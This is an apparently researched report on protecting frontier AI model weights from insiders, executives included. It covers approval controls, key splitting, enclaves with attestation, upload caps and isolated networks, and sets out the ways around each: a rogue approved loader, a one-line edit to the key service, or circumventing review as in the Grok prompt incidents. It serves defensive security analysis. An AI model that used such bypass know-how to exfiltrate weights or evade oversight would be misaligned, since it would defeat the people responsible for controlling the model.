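A whistleblower channel is meant to give every witness the same advantage. Instead of telling a manager, an employee can go to an inspector general, a board member, a regulator or a hotline run by another company. In the earlier formula, a good channel raises the chance of action, a, and lowers the chance of retaliation, r. US law also lets the SEC pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, which gives them another reason to report.

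It is hard to measure how well such channels work, because unreported wrongdoing produces no tips to count. A hotline may receive few tips because staff are honest or because they are afraid. The many tips in the ACFE survey don't establish how well these channels work, because those tips concerned offenders of all ranks and included tips to ordinary managers.

FTX shows how a company can neutralise reports that stay inside it. The *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024), by a former prosecutor whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine the company, covers FTX's whistleblowers. Cleary identified settlements totalling more than $25 million with seven of them, most of it for five people who had alleged systemic wrongdoing, according to CryptoNewz's *FTX Group Paid $25 Million In Settlement To Whistleblowers Before Collapse*. The payments averaged more than $3.5 million, a strong incentive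 to drop a complaint. One of the seven was an executive at FTX's American exchange, according to The Block's *FTX Group paid 25 million to settle whistleblowers claims*. FTX kept no record of employees' complaints and settled the claims instead of investigating them.

The CIA's inspector general was a more independent channel, but it worked slowly. The official who had been told about Deutch's computer contacted the inspector general, Frederick Hitz, the next day. Hitz advised him to keep documents but left the case to the security office, where he thought it belonged. Another official, a lawyer, was uneasy about Deutch's earlier request to keep the computers. He wrote a memo about it, sealed the only copy in an envelope and did not tell his superior, O'Neil. He said he had never done this before in his career.

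The inspector general's office took over only in early 1998, when the head of the stalled security inquiry met one of the office's investigators about another case. He wrongly assumed that the office was already looking into Deutch and described the obstacles he had faced. The office reported the case to the Justice Department within six weeks, and almost everything that later happened to Deutch and his colleagues followed from that conversation. The channel could be used against a former director, but for more than a year nobody who ran it felt obliged to do so. A rule that allegations against top officials go automatically to the inspector general would have made the chance conversation unnecessary.

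Fear can also keep people away from an independent office. In May 2000 a CIA employee told the inspector general that the agency's new executive director had misled Congress. He claimed to speak for a group of senior officers who feared retribution if they came forward, according to The Black Vault's *CIA/IG Investigation*. His information was second-hand, so it is weak evidence about the executive director. But if his claim about the officers was true, even senior people were too afraid to approach a legally independent inspector general themselves.

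Barings had six months to act after its audit, and so did FTX after the message from LedgerX. An AI company would have far less time if an executive ordered a copy of a model. To protect the weights, the engineer who receives the order has to contact someone outside the executive's control before starting the transfer.

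## Requiring several people to approve

Under multi-party authorization, the system will not release the weights until more than one person agrees, so an engineer who receives an improper order from an executive does not have to stop it alone.

### From request to expiry

In *Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post, Anthropic called for "two-party control" over every system that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy advanced models. It pointed out that food producers and financial firms already rely on similar reviews. Under this design, nobody has permanent access to the most critical systems. Staff ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason.

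Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the company required a second person to approve access to its model weights. An engineer who needs to move a model to a new group of servers, for example, submits a request explaining why and confirms it with a physical security key, so that someone who has only the engineer's password cannot get access. A second person reviews the request. If they approve it, the system grants access for a limited period and then withdraws it automatically. Plans that the company published in October 2024 on its web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) also said that the permission should cover only the actions the task needs. In this example, the engineer might get two hours to copy one file between two named servers.

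The permission's expiry mainly hinders hackers. If the engineer needs the weights for two hours a month, a hacker who takes over the account at a random moment has about a 1 in 365 chance of finding the permission active. An insider can wait for a good excuse to request access.

Against an insider, a narrow permission matters more than a second person's approval. The approver agrees to a stated purpose and usually can't watch what the engineer does afterwards. If the permission covers only copying between two servers, the engineer can't use it to copy files to a portable drive, even if the approver asked no questions.

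Anthropic did not claim that its security standard at the time, ASL-3, would stop the people who use this system. The standard covered "basic" insiders, who had no access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who included anyone able to request even temporary access. Anthropic had widened this exclusion in the same month. The previous version of its policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two-party control may still stop some of the excluded insiders, and Anthropic said it would strengthen these protections for higher security levels. But the main benefit it described was that a hacker who takes over one account is less likely to reach the weights.

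The 2025 version was also narrower than the 2023 proposal. It required a second person for access to weights but extra reviews for only some code changes, so it was better suited to preventing theft than tampering.

### Splitting a key

An approval system is software, and an administrator who can change it may be able to approve their own request. Cryptography can require several people's approval without relying on a setting that an administrator could change. The company encrypts the weights and divides the key into n shares, one for each key-holder. Any k of the key-holders can rebuild the key, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method for dividing a key this way.

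For k = 2 the method uses a straight line. Endlessly many lines pass through one point, but only one passes through two. Suppose the secret is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

The secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0. Three key-holders each get the line's height at a different point: the first gets 10 at x = 1, the second 13 at x = 2 and the third 16 at x = 3. If the first and third share their numbers, they can calculate the slope, (16 − 10) ÷ (3 − 1) = 3, and subtract it from the first height to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

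Alone, the first key-holder knows only that the line has a height of 10 at x = 1. The secret could be 6 with a slope of 4, or 8 with a slope of 2. But this simple version leaks some information, because if everyone knows that the slope is a positive whole number, the first key-holder can tell that the secret is below 10. Real systems prevent this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number.

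With the prime number 11, the three shares become 10, 2 and 5. The second and third key-holders find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and then a secret of 2 − 2 × 3 = −4, which becomes 7 when they add 11. For each possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one slope from 0 to 10 would have given the first key-holder a share of 10. Because the company chose the slope at random, all 11 secrets remain equally likely to someone who has only that share.

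To require three people, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. In general it uses a curve of the form

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. A real key is so large that the prime has dozens of digits.

A company that splits a key among five people and requires any three of them to use it can lose two shares without losing the key, and two dishonest key-holders can't use it on their own. Requiring all five makes collusion harder, but losing one share locks everyone out permanently.

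A chief executive can't waive the mathematical requirement for enough shares, but can still pressure the people who hold them. Splitting a key also protects it only while it is in pieces. When the key-holders combine their shares, anyone who controls the computer they use may be able to copy the whole key and use it without them. More complex schemes avoid this by letting key-holders use a key jointly without putting it together. Even so, a company runs its models all day on many servers, which need the weights in usable form. Key-splitting therefore suits a backup copy, or a master key that the company rarely needs, better than everyday work.

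### Two approvers with the same boss

Requiring more approvers should make an improper request less likely to get through, provided their mistakes are independent. If each approver lets through an improper request with probability 0.05, the chance that two both do so is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400. With three approvers, the chance falls to one in 8,000.

Now suppose that both approvers report to the person who wants the weights, and that there is a 0.2 chance that pressure from this boss moves them both. The chance that the request succeeds is

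0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.202

which is about 80 times as high. The table applies the same method to other arrangements. The outside approver in the last two rows doesn't depend on the boss but is otherwise no more careful than the rest.

| Who must approve | Chance that an improper request succeeds |
|---|---|
| One person under the boss | 24% |
| Two people under the boss | 20.2% |
| Ten people under the boss | 20.0% |
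| One outsider | 5% |
| One person under the boss and one outsider | 1.2% |

Going from two approvers to ten adds almost no protection if they all have the same boss, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from pressure they share. Replacing one of the two with an outsider makes the control about 17 times as strong. The numbers are invented, but the approvers' independence matters far more than how many there are whenever shared pressure is much more likely than an independent mistake.

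An outsider may understand the work less well and be easier to fool. If the outsider let through 20% of improper requests instead of 5%, the pair in the last row would still let through only 4.8%. A convincing lie is a bigger problem, because two approvers who read the same false reason may both believe it, even if they have never met and have different employers. At least one of them has to check the reason with someone other than the person who gave it.

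Allowing more people to approve requests can make the control weaker. Suppose a request needs one approval, any of 20 colleagues can give it, and each has an independent 5% chance of letting an improper request through. An engineer who asks them one after another has a 64% chance of finding someone who agrees. If the rule requires two approvals from the same 20 people, the chance of getting both is still 26%. In practice, some of those who refused would probably report the engineer. The company can also have software choose the approver and block a rejected request until somebody has looked into it.

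Two or more people colluded in 49% of the detected frauds in ACFE's 2026 survey. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls more easily.

But the survey can't show how often two-person rules fail. Where such a rule works, it stops people acting alone, so the frauds that remain involve collusion. Larger frauds may also need more people, whatever the controls. Many of the accomplices were suppliers or customers rather than colleagues who might have had to approve something. Collusion with customers had the highest median loss, $372,000, compared with $200,000 for collusion with other employees. For an AI company, the equivalent might be an engineer working with someone at a partner firm that has asked for a copy of a model.

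### One person with two passwords

All of these calculations assume that a second person is involved. At Punjab National Bank, a large bank mostly owned by the Indian government, one person was supposed to send certain messages to other banks and another to review them. According to Reuters' *PNB fraud* (2018), which drew on court documents and interviews with executives, a deputy manager at a Mumbai branch had passwords that let him do both. In at least some cases, a more junior official could do the same.

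The messages were guarantees that let Punjab National Bank's customers borrow from banks abroad. If a customer did not repay, Punjab National Bank had to. Three firms linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi were the customers in this case. Goozée (2022), the British judge who heard India's request to extradite Modi, found in *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak Modi* that the deputy manager had issued the guarantees without the proper cash deposits and without entering them in the bank's central records. The bank's investigators put the loss at about $1 billion on 150 unpaid guarantees from 2017, and counted about 1,200 unrecorded guarantees since 2011.

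The messaging system had no link to the bank's accounts, so staff had to enter each guarantee in the books by hand. The deputy manager could supply the second approval and then leave the guarantee out of the books. The bank discovered the problem in January 2018, more than seven months after he retired, when the firms asked for new guarantees and his former colleagues insisted on cash.

The judge decided only that Modi had a case to answer. Modi's lawyers argued that the bank had known about the arrangement for years and accepted it. In March 2026, an English court refused to reopen his appeal against extradition, according to 3 Raymond Buildings (2026), the chambers of barristers who act for India.

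A senior executive told Reuters that staff shared passwords as a shortcut when many customers came in. If so, the habit was probably innocent at first, and it would have made one more shared password look normal. The bank also had people who could have noticed. NDTV's *PNB Internal Report Reveals Lapses That Led To $2 Billion Fraud* reported that the bank's own inquiry found failings by 54 officials, from clerks to auditors and heads of regional offices. Reuters' *PNB scam* (2018) reported that Indian investigators also alleged that senior executives misled the central bank in late 2016 about how their bank handled its messaging system.

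Physical security keys like Anthropic's make this kind of sharing harder because, unlike a password, a key can be carried by only one person at a time. A busy approver could still leave a key in a drawer for the team to use, just as Linwei Ding's colleague at Google scanned Ding's badge for him. An accountant at Ernst & Young told Reuters that most private banks in India sent such messages through a central office and linked the messaging system to their accounts. Using a central office puts the second person outside the branch manager's control, and linking the messaging system to the accounts creates the record automatically.

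### Rules that people could get round

The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted a two-person rule for its data centres and machine rooms after its contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents in 2012 and 2013. The rule was one of 40 measures against insiders. Auditors from the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of these measures and judged in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) that the NSA had only partly carried out the two-person rule. The agency had no guidance on managing keys, and the auditors found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked at three of the four sites they visited. Someone who entered such a room with a partner for a routine repair might have been able to reach other machines.

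The NSA had also planned to reduce the number of people with special privileges on its computers and the number who could move data with portable storage devices, but it did not know how many of either it had. It had recorded the privileged users on a spreadsheet that it could no longer produce, and its list of people who could move data had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's theft was discovered. The agency made those people apply again, counted the applications, and reported a reduction from an earlier estimate that it could not support. Their number then rose steadily for a year.

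In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that some measures the agency considered complete were only partly complete. The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the threat was urgent, and that its layers of protection had significantly reduced the risk. That may well be true, but the public version of the audit is heavily redacted, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) noted, so outsiders can't tell how often one person could get in alone.

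The NSA's auditors learned about the racks by going to the rooms and trying the racks themselves. If an AI company's board reads in a status report that two-party control is complete, it could similarly ask an outside tester to try to obtain the weights without anyone else's approval.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a change to the system prompt of the chatbot Grok took effect without a second person's approval. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, so changing it can alter every user's answers. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to an xAI co-founder, an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company then reversed it.

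Three months later, at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, someone changed Grok's system prompt again, and Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". It promised to publish its system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night.

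At least one person was able to avoid xAI's review process, but the statement did not name them or explain how they did it, so it is unclear whether their rank helped. In both incidents, users quickly noticed the problem because they could see the prompt or its effects. They would have been much less likely to notice a stolen copy of the weights or a backdoor that waits for a rare trigger. Publishing the prompts lets people outside xAI review them, but this helps only if the published text matches what Grok receives.

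### Emergencies

If a service fails while the only approver is asleep, staff need another way in. Many companies keep an emergency account, often called "break-glass" access, that lets one person act immediately and raises an alarm. While someone is using it, the company has replaced a preventive control with a detective one. An executive who can use the account, or tell someone else to, faces only a later review by people who may work for them.

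The better remedy is to make it rare for an emergency to occur when no approver is available. If three people are on call and each has an independent 90% chance of answering within ten minutes, the chance that at least one answers is 99.9%. A short rota also gives a dishonest engineer fewer approvers to try than a list of 20 would.

The company can also limit what the emergency account can do. Restarting a service may require servers to load the weights, but it hardly ever requires a person to copy them out of the company's systems. If the emergency account can't copy them out, someone who misuses it may disrupt the service but can't use it to steal the weights, which the company could never undo.

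Exceptions also occur outside emergencies. In its 2025 account of its controls, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as work it still had to do, along with better tracking of whether staff closed exceptions on time. It did not say how many exceptions there were or who could grant them.

### Approving without reading

Nearly all requests are legitimate, so approvers may stop reading them carefully, like the analysts who face 50 false alarms. Checks at Indian banks had this problem. A former senior official of India's central bank told Onmanorama (2018) that the internal auditor "sometimes… just blindly signs whatever is given to him".

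A company can find out how bad the problem is by planting improper requests, the way airports test their staff with fake weapons. If approvers let through three out of 60, the company has a rough estimate of the 0.05 in the calculation above. It can also put an executive's name on half of the planted requests and compare the results to get some idea of the effect of pressure. Somebody other than the executives would have to run the test, and staff would have to know that such tests take place, so that refusing an executive becomes normal.

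Language models can also help review requests. Anthropic used its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. A senior insider can't pressure a model by threatening to fire it, and a model can review the fortieth request of the day as closely as the first. But ten copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a company can't treat them as independent approvers. Anyone who can change the model's instructions, as someone did with Grok's, may also be able to change its decisions.

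### The cost in researchers' time

Suppose 200 researchers each make three requests a week, and for each request the researcher waits 15 minutes and the approver reads for five. The total is 200 hours a week, about the working time of five people. In a company that is racing its rivals, managers will be under pressure to relax the rule, and researchers will look for shortcuts like those in Mumbai.

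Anthropic acknowledged in its 2023 post that security can interfere with productivity but argued that companies can limit the effect. The most promising method in Anthropic's October 2024 plans was to give researchers good tools that don't expose the weights. For example, a researcher testing how a model answers 10,000 questions doesn't need the weights, so the tool can run the model on a protected server and return only the answers.

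If such tools reduced the number of people who need direct access from 200 to 20, requests would fall from 600 a week to 60. The lost time would fall to 20 hours, and approvers could spend half an hour reading each request and still spend less time reading in total than before. The change would also bring the number of people with access close to the low tens that some of RAND's experts recommended. It would do less to prevent tampering with training data and code.

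## Limits built into hardware and networks

An approver can give in to pressure, but a hardware-enforced limit is built into chips or devices so that an ordinary administrator's account cannot lift it. If an executive orders an engineer to copy the weights past such a limit, the engineer can truthfully answer that the system does not allow it. A company can use these limits to restrict the key that decrypts the weights, cap how fast data leaves a data centre, or block the data centre from having a general outside connection.

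### A key that only approved software can get

A company can store its weights in encrypted form, but it has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are not yet practical for large AI models. In an ordinary data centre, a server administrator can therefore read the decrypted weights from the server's memory.

A hardware security module solves part of this problem. It is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and uses it on request but has no command for revealing it. But if the module decrypts the weights for anyone with the right account, the weights are still readable on that person's machine. Confidential computing protects the machine by letting its processor run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, whose memory even the server's operating system cannot read.

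Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security firm and the AI company, describes how to connect the enclave to the key:

1. The server fetches the encrypted weights and starts a small loading program in an enclave.
2. The chip calculates a hash of that program and signs a statement of the result, using a key that depends on the manufacturer's hardware. This signed statement is an attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, with which anyone can lock a message that only the enclave can open.
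3. A key service, which holds the key to the weights, checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved programs.
4. If both checks succeed, the service locks the key to the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The enclave opens it, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

Encrypted weights and users' requests go into the enclave, and only the model's answers should come out.

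Suppose the hash of the approved program begins with 7c41. An engineer follows an executive's order to add a line that writes the decrypted weights to a portable drive. The hash of the altered program begins with e90b, so the key service does not send the key. The engineer can still copy the encrypted file, but nobody can run a model from it. The control works even if nobody reads a log or questions the executive's reasons.

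Allowing only an approved program to decrypt the weights protects them only if that program is safe, since it could in principle send them anywhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a simple program that can load many different models, so it seldom needs to change, with source code that every party can audit. This suits answering customers' requests better than research, where people write new training code every day and constantly need to run programs that nobody has approved yet.

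Training also leaves an unencrypted copy of the weights, unless it took place in an enclave too. The company has to destroy that copy and any unprotected backups, or a thief can take one of those instead of breaking into the enclave. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that a company may want to keep the weights out of its own reach from the start of training. This would restrain an executive the most, but it is also the hardest option to build.

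An enclave does not prevent misuse by people who are allowed to send requests. If an executive has permission to use a model without safeguards, the approved program will answer their questions about cyberattacks.

### What the protection costs in speed

NVIDIA's H100 chips and its newer Blackwell chips support confidential computing. NVIDIA also promotes software that lets companies use the feature without rewriting their programs. A company might still avoid the feature if it made models much slower.

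*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system with one H100, repeatedly swapping language models in and out of the chip's memory, did 45% to 70% more work with confidential computing turned off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, each of which stayed loaded during its test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the smallest slowdown, in tests on up to eight newer B200 chips, but Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company.

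The H100 tests measured the gap as a share of the slower speed, which makes it look larger. The table converts their results to the share of work lost.

| Test | Task | Work lost with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | Swapping models on one H100 | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | Serving one model on one H100 | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Serving models on B200s, well configured | About 1–3% |
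| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |

The tests used different models and software as well as different chips, so newer hardware may explain only part of the improvement. Configuration also has a large effect. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30% to 40% on the same B200s with standard software not adjusted for confidential computing.

They also showed that the slowdown comes from encrypting everything that enters or leaves the chip, including the instructions from the main processor. The chip still calculates at full speed. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, and a simplified version of a language model needed about 181 instructions to produce the next piece of text. Sending them one at a time made the protected chip 2.4 times slower than an unprotected one, while sending them as a single bundle made it only 4% slower.

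Training is harder to speed up because the chips constantly exchange encrypted results. If training GPT-4 cost $78 million, as estimated, a slowdown of 10% to 13% would have added roughly $10 million, which is a lot for a security measure but not much compared with losing the model. However, Asad and Grunseid tested eight chips in one machine and did not test connections between machines, so their results are a poor guide to a training run on many thousands of chips. The protected mode also disables some tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because they could leak what is in memory.

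### Apple's servers without an administrator's way in

Apple already runs AI services on servers that its own administrators cannot freely inspect. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes the system, which handles requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed the system to protect users' data, but its methods are also relevant to protecting model weights.

Administrators normally control a server remotely by logging in and typing commands. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, and gave its administrators only a fixed set of measurements. It made no exception for outages, so the system has no break-glass account.

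A user's phone enforces the rules by checking the server's attestation against a public log of approved software before sending a request. If the server's software is not in the log, the phone sends nothing. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot secretly remove them. Apple promised to publish each version of the software within 90 days or when an update became available, whichever came first, for outside researchers to examine.

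An Apple executive who wanted to read users' requests could order a special version of the software, but that version would have to appear in the public log. The log is a detective control that supports the preventive one. It does not fully protect users from Apple, because Apple also writes the phone software that does the checking.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent ledger of all the hardware. For components whose compromise could do the most damage, attestation depends on at least two chips from independent vendors, so a thief who subverted one vendor's chip would still fail the other's check. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

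To protect weights in this way, an AI company would have the key service do the phone's job and send the key only to servers whose software was in the log. The company would also have to give up convenient access to its own machines, which is easier for a finished service like Apple's than for a research group that is still changing its model.

### Caps on outgoing data

Most secrets take up little storage, whereas the weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more. The documents that Linwei Ding took from Google, for example, would have fitted on any portable drive. Ryan Greenblatt argued in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) that their size makes weights unusually easy to protect. A company can limit how fast data leaves the data centre, even if it does not know which data is being stolen.

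Requests and training data come in as fast as the company likes. A device on the outgoing cable counts what leaves and holds anything above the limit. With S bytes of weights and an outgoing capacity of C bits per second, the shortest possible time to copy them is

T = 8 × S ÷ C

because a byte contains eight bits. For an illustrative model of one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, the results are as follows.

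| Outgoing capacity | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

The cap needs to cover the total data sent from all servers. Otherwise a thief could send a small piece of the weights from each of several thousand machines.

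The slower speeds give detective controls time to work. At 10 megabits per second, an analyst who reviews yesterday's traffic each morning and needs another day to get the connection cut would stop the copy before a quarter of the weights were gone. Without that review, the cap would only delay the full copy by nine days.

The delay matters even more when the thief is an executive. An engineer who obeys an order to send out the weights at full speed has 13 minutes to reconsider before the copy finishes. With the lower cap, the engineer could call a board member on the third day and still leave time to stop the copy. At 100 kilobits per second, the model would probably be obsolete before the copy finished, so the cap would prevent the theft even if nobody noticed it.

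A company with customers can't set the cap that low, because the answers it sends them leave by the same route. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) guessed in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that a company like OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day. That averages 93 megabits per second, and a cap at that level would delay a thief by only about a day.

One proposal is to compress the model's answers before they leave the protected data centre. Inside, a small model that the company doesn't mind losing predicts each next piece of the answer, and the system sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. Outside, an identical copy makes the same predictions and uses the corrections to reconstruct the text. On real conversations with chatbots, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size, and to about 10% with versions of the small model trained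 on particular subjects. Weights are much less predictable, so they compress far less.

Shrunk to 10% of its size, a terabyte of daily answers takes up 100 gigabytes. A line of 10 megabits per second can carry 108 gigabytes a day, so the nine-day cap becomes just about possible. The company would need some spare capacity for busy hours, though, and a thief could use that capacity too. The size estimates are also rough. One reader of the proposal put the weights and the daily text of a single data centre at between one and ten terabytes each.

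A thief also has to share the line with customers. Taking all of its capacity for nine days would cut off every customer and be noticed at once. A thief who used only a tenth of it might escape attention but would need three months. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, thought it would be hard to use much of the capacity unnoticed, since the stolen data might have to be disguised as ordinary answers. He gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to enter the building, and a 60% chance that serious work on them would provide a useful defence.

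Anthropic announced preliminary caps of this kind in May 2025. It expected to tighten them until it was very difficult for anyone to steal the weights before being detected. An early benefit was that the caps forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

If the cap is only a software setting, a network administrator can raise it, and an executive can tell the administrator to do so. Greenblatt therefore suggested using outgoing cables that physically cannot exceed the cap, with several independent devices to measure the traffic. To raise the limit, someone would then have to enter the building and replace equipment, which takes longer and is harder to disguise as routine work.

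Limiting network speed does not protect the ideas behind a model, because they take up so little data. Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of an industry task force on SL5 security, pointed out in her talk *Security* (2025) that valuable training methods can be just a couple of lines of code. RAND made a similar point in a later report on protecting such methods. They are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so an executive who leaves for a rival takes some of them along.

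### Isolated networks

A company can go further and disconnect the systems that hold the weights from the internet. Software, training data and instructions then enter through a few controlled points, where staff or programs check them for malicious code. Results leave through similar points, which let out only approved kinds of data, such as a table of test scores. Some links can be physically one-way, so data can come in but not go out.

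Such a network can still cover several buildings, connected by encrypted lines that carry nothing else. But anyone who uses it has to work in those buildings or through a tightly restricted remote connection. A researcher who needs a new piece of public software can't simply download it. Thiergart observed that AI companies depend on fast innovation and that their engineers don't want to move to data centres in the desert. She listed as an open question whether a company could still serve a model at SL5.

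Anthropic has reported on its attempts more openly than most. Its *Previous goals* preserves a list of possible "moonshot" security projects that it published in February 2026. One was a small imitation of its research systems under extreme security, with isolated networks and "green lines" for limited remote access. Another was a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development. By April it had chosen the isolated environment but not the study.

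In May the company postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

Anthropic reported on October 19, 2026 that it had built a prototype of the isolated environment. Most of the work went into running real tasks there to see how much isolation would reduce productivity, but the company did not publish a figure. It had started adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems and planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". That is a faster start than its doubts in May suggested, but serving a finished model is easier to isolate than research.

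The prototype did not focus on the physical security that such a network would need. This matters especially for insiders, because disconnecting the internet does not stop them from plugging in a portable drive. At 10 gigabits per second, the drive could receive a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The company has to disable the ports or search people as they leave, and an executive may expect the guards to skip the search.

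Anthropic's other moonshot aimed to detect tampering by checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. If someone secretly replaces the approved model with an altered one, the outputs should fail the check. By October, Anthropic had a prototype that worked on the systems serving its users, and it was signing all text sent to and from its models within the company. The signatures had exposed one rare, harmless fault.

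This check would have limited value against an insider who poisons the training data, because the altered weights would be the official ones and their outputs would pass.

### Who can enter the building

The owner of a data centre has physical access to the machines, and researchers showed in 2025 that such access can defeat the protections of current chips. SecurityWeek reported, however, that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections.

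If an AI company rents computers from a cloud provider, the technicians who can open them work for the provider, and the AI company's chief executive can't promote or fire them. If the company builds its own data centre, the chief executive has authority over the technicians and guards as well as the engineers. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical data-centre security to its goals because it was expanding its own data centres. The move may well make the weights safer from outsiders, but it also puts another group under the executives' control.

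Apple assumes some attackers will reach its machines. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each server, fits a switch that reveals tampering, and has several teams compare records when the server arrives. An observer from outside Apple monitors this process, which helps against a senior insider for the same reason an outside approver does.

### The root of trust

The root of trust is the key, chip or person on which all the other checks in a system ultimately depend. A key service sends the decryption key to any program whose hash is on an approved list, and a person decides what goes on that list. An executive who can direct that person can get approval for a new program that loads the model, answers questions and also copies the weights to a drive. The chip will attest to this program and the key service will send it the key, as both were designed to do, so the executive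 can take the weights without breaking the encryption.

An insider may find it simpler to change the key service's rules. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a company that keeps both its encrypted weights and its key service in one cloud account. Anyone who controls the main administrator's account can, with a single edit, give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. Moving the key service to the company's own machine removes this weakness, but the company then has to build a secure key service itself, which is difficult. Generating the key inside the enclave and never letting it out is more secure still.

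If the key exists only in the memory of running machines, a long power cut could destroy it and make the encrypted weights useless. The company will probably want a recovery key, and whoever holds it can decrypt the weights on any computer without attestation.

The person who builds the approved program can also add a leak that auditors won't find in the source code. Computers run a translated version of that code, and the leak can be added during the translation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the build process exactly repeatable, so that two organisations can build the program separately and compare hashes of the results. If the hashes match, neither organisation has added anything on its own, though both could have used the same compromised tool.

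Caps and isolated networks have similar weak points, because somebody can authorise a faster cable or approve an unusual file for release. The company has to choose who can grant these exceptions for each kind of limit.

| Who can lift the limit | What a chief executive would need | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One executive | Their own decision, or an order to the person in charge | The limit doesn't bind the top of the company |
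| Several employees | Enough of them to give in | They have the same boss |
| An outside body | Its consent, or a lie that it believes | It could misuse the power or lose the key |
| The company and an outside body together | Both to agree | Either can delay an urgent change |

Giving the power to one executive still protects the weights from everyone else. It may also deter that executive slightly, because a signature made with a personal key is harder to blame on an engineer than a spoken order. But it does little to stop the executive from stealing the weights, and a hacker who obtains the key gains all of the executive's power.

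Splitting the key among several employees is better than giving it to one, because none of them can lift the limit alone. But they still have the same boss, and a chief executive who can replace the key-holders could end this protection at the next reorganisation.

An outside body, such as an auditor or a public agency, doesn't report to anyone at the company, although it may depend on the company for fees. If it alone holds the recovery key, its staff become senior insiders with access to the weights, and a government might pressure them.

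Requiring signatures from both the company and the outside body avoids much of this danger, because neither can release the weights without the other. Programs that only load and run a finished model may need a new signature only a few times a year, so the extra delay should be tolerable. The old version can keep serving customers while the outside body examines the new one. Urgent security repairs can't wait that long, so the outside body would need people on call for them. Joint signing would be much harder to apply to training code that changes every day.

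A public log like Apple's could add another check. The company could set the key service to accept a new program only after its hash had been in the log for a week. An executive who persuaded both signatories would still have to wait, and during that week anyone watching the log could ask what the new program was for. The waiting period is a rule in the key service's software, so the company would need to require the same two signatures to change it.

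## What company policies and public rules require of executives

An AI company can give an outside body a share of the power to release its weights, but whether it has to depends on its own commitments and the law, not on its hardware. Company policies and public rules often mention insiders, but few specify whether the term includes the chief executive. Many are also unclear about whether the company must stop insiders or only record what they do.

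### RAND's levels

RAND's security levels cover insider threats from SL3 up. At SL4 and SL5, the attackers include state agencies that can bribe, blackmail or plant an employee. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues urged companies in their 2024 report to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, and set up programmes to spot insider threats. For SL5, they recommended starting work on physical limits on outgoing data, isolated networks, and hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights.

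The near-term steps include both recording and prevention, while the SL5 projects are almost entirely preventive. But the SL scale ranks attackers by skill and resources, so a company that aims for SL3 has promised some protection against insiders in general but very little against its own executives.

### How Anthropic defined an insider in 2025

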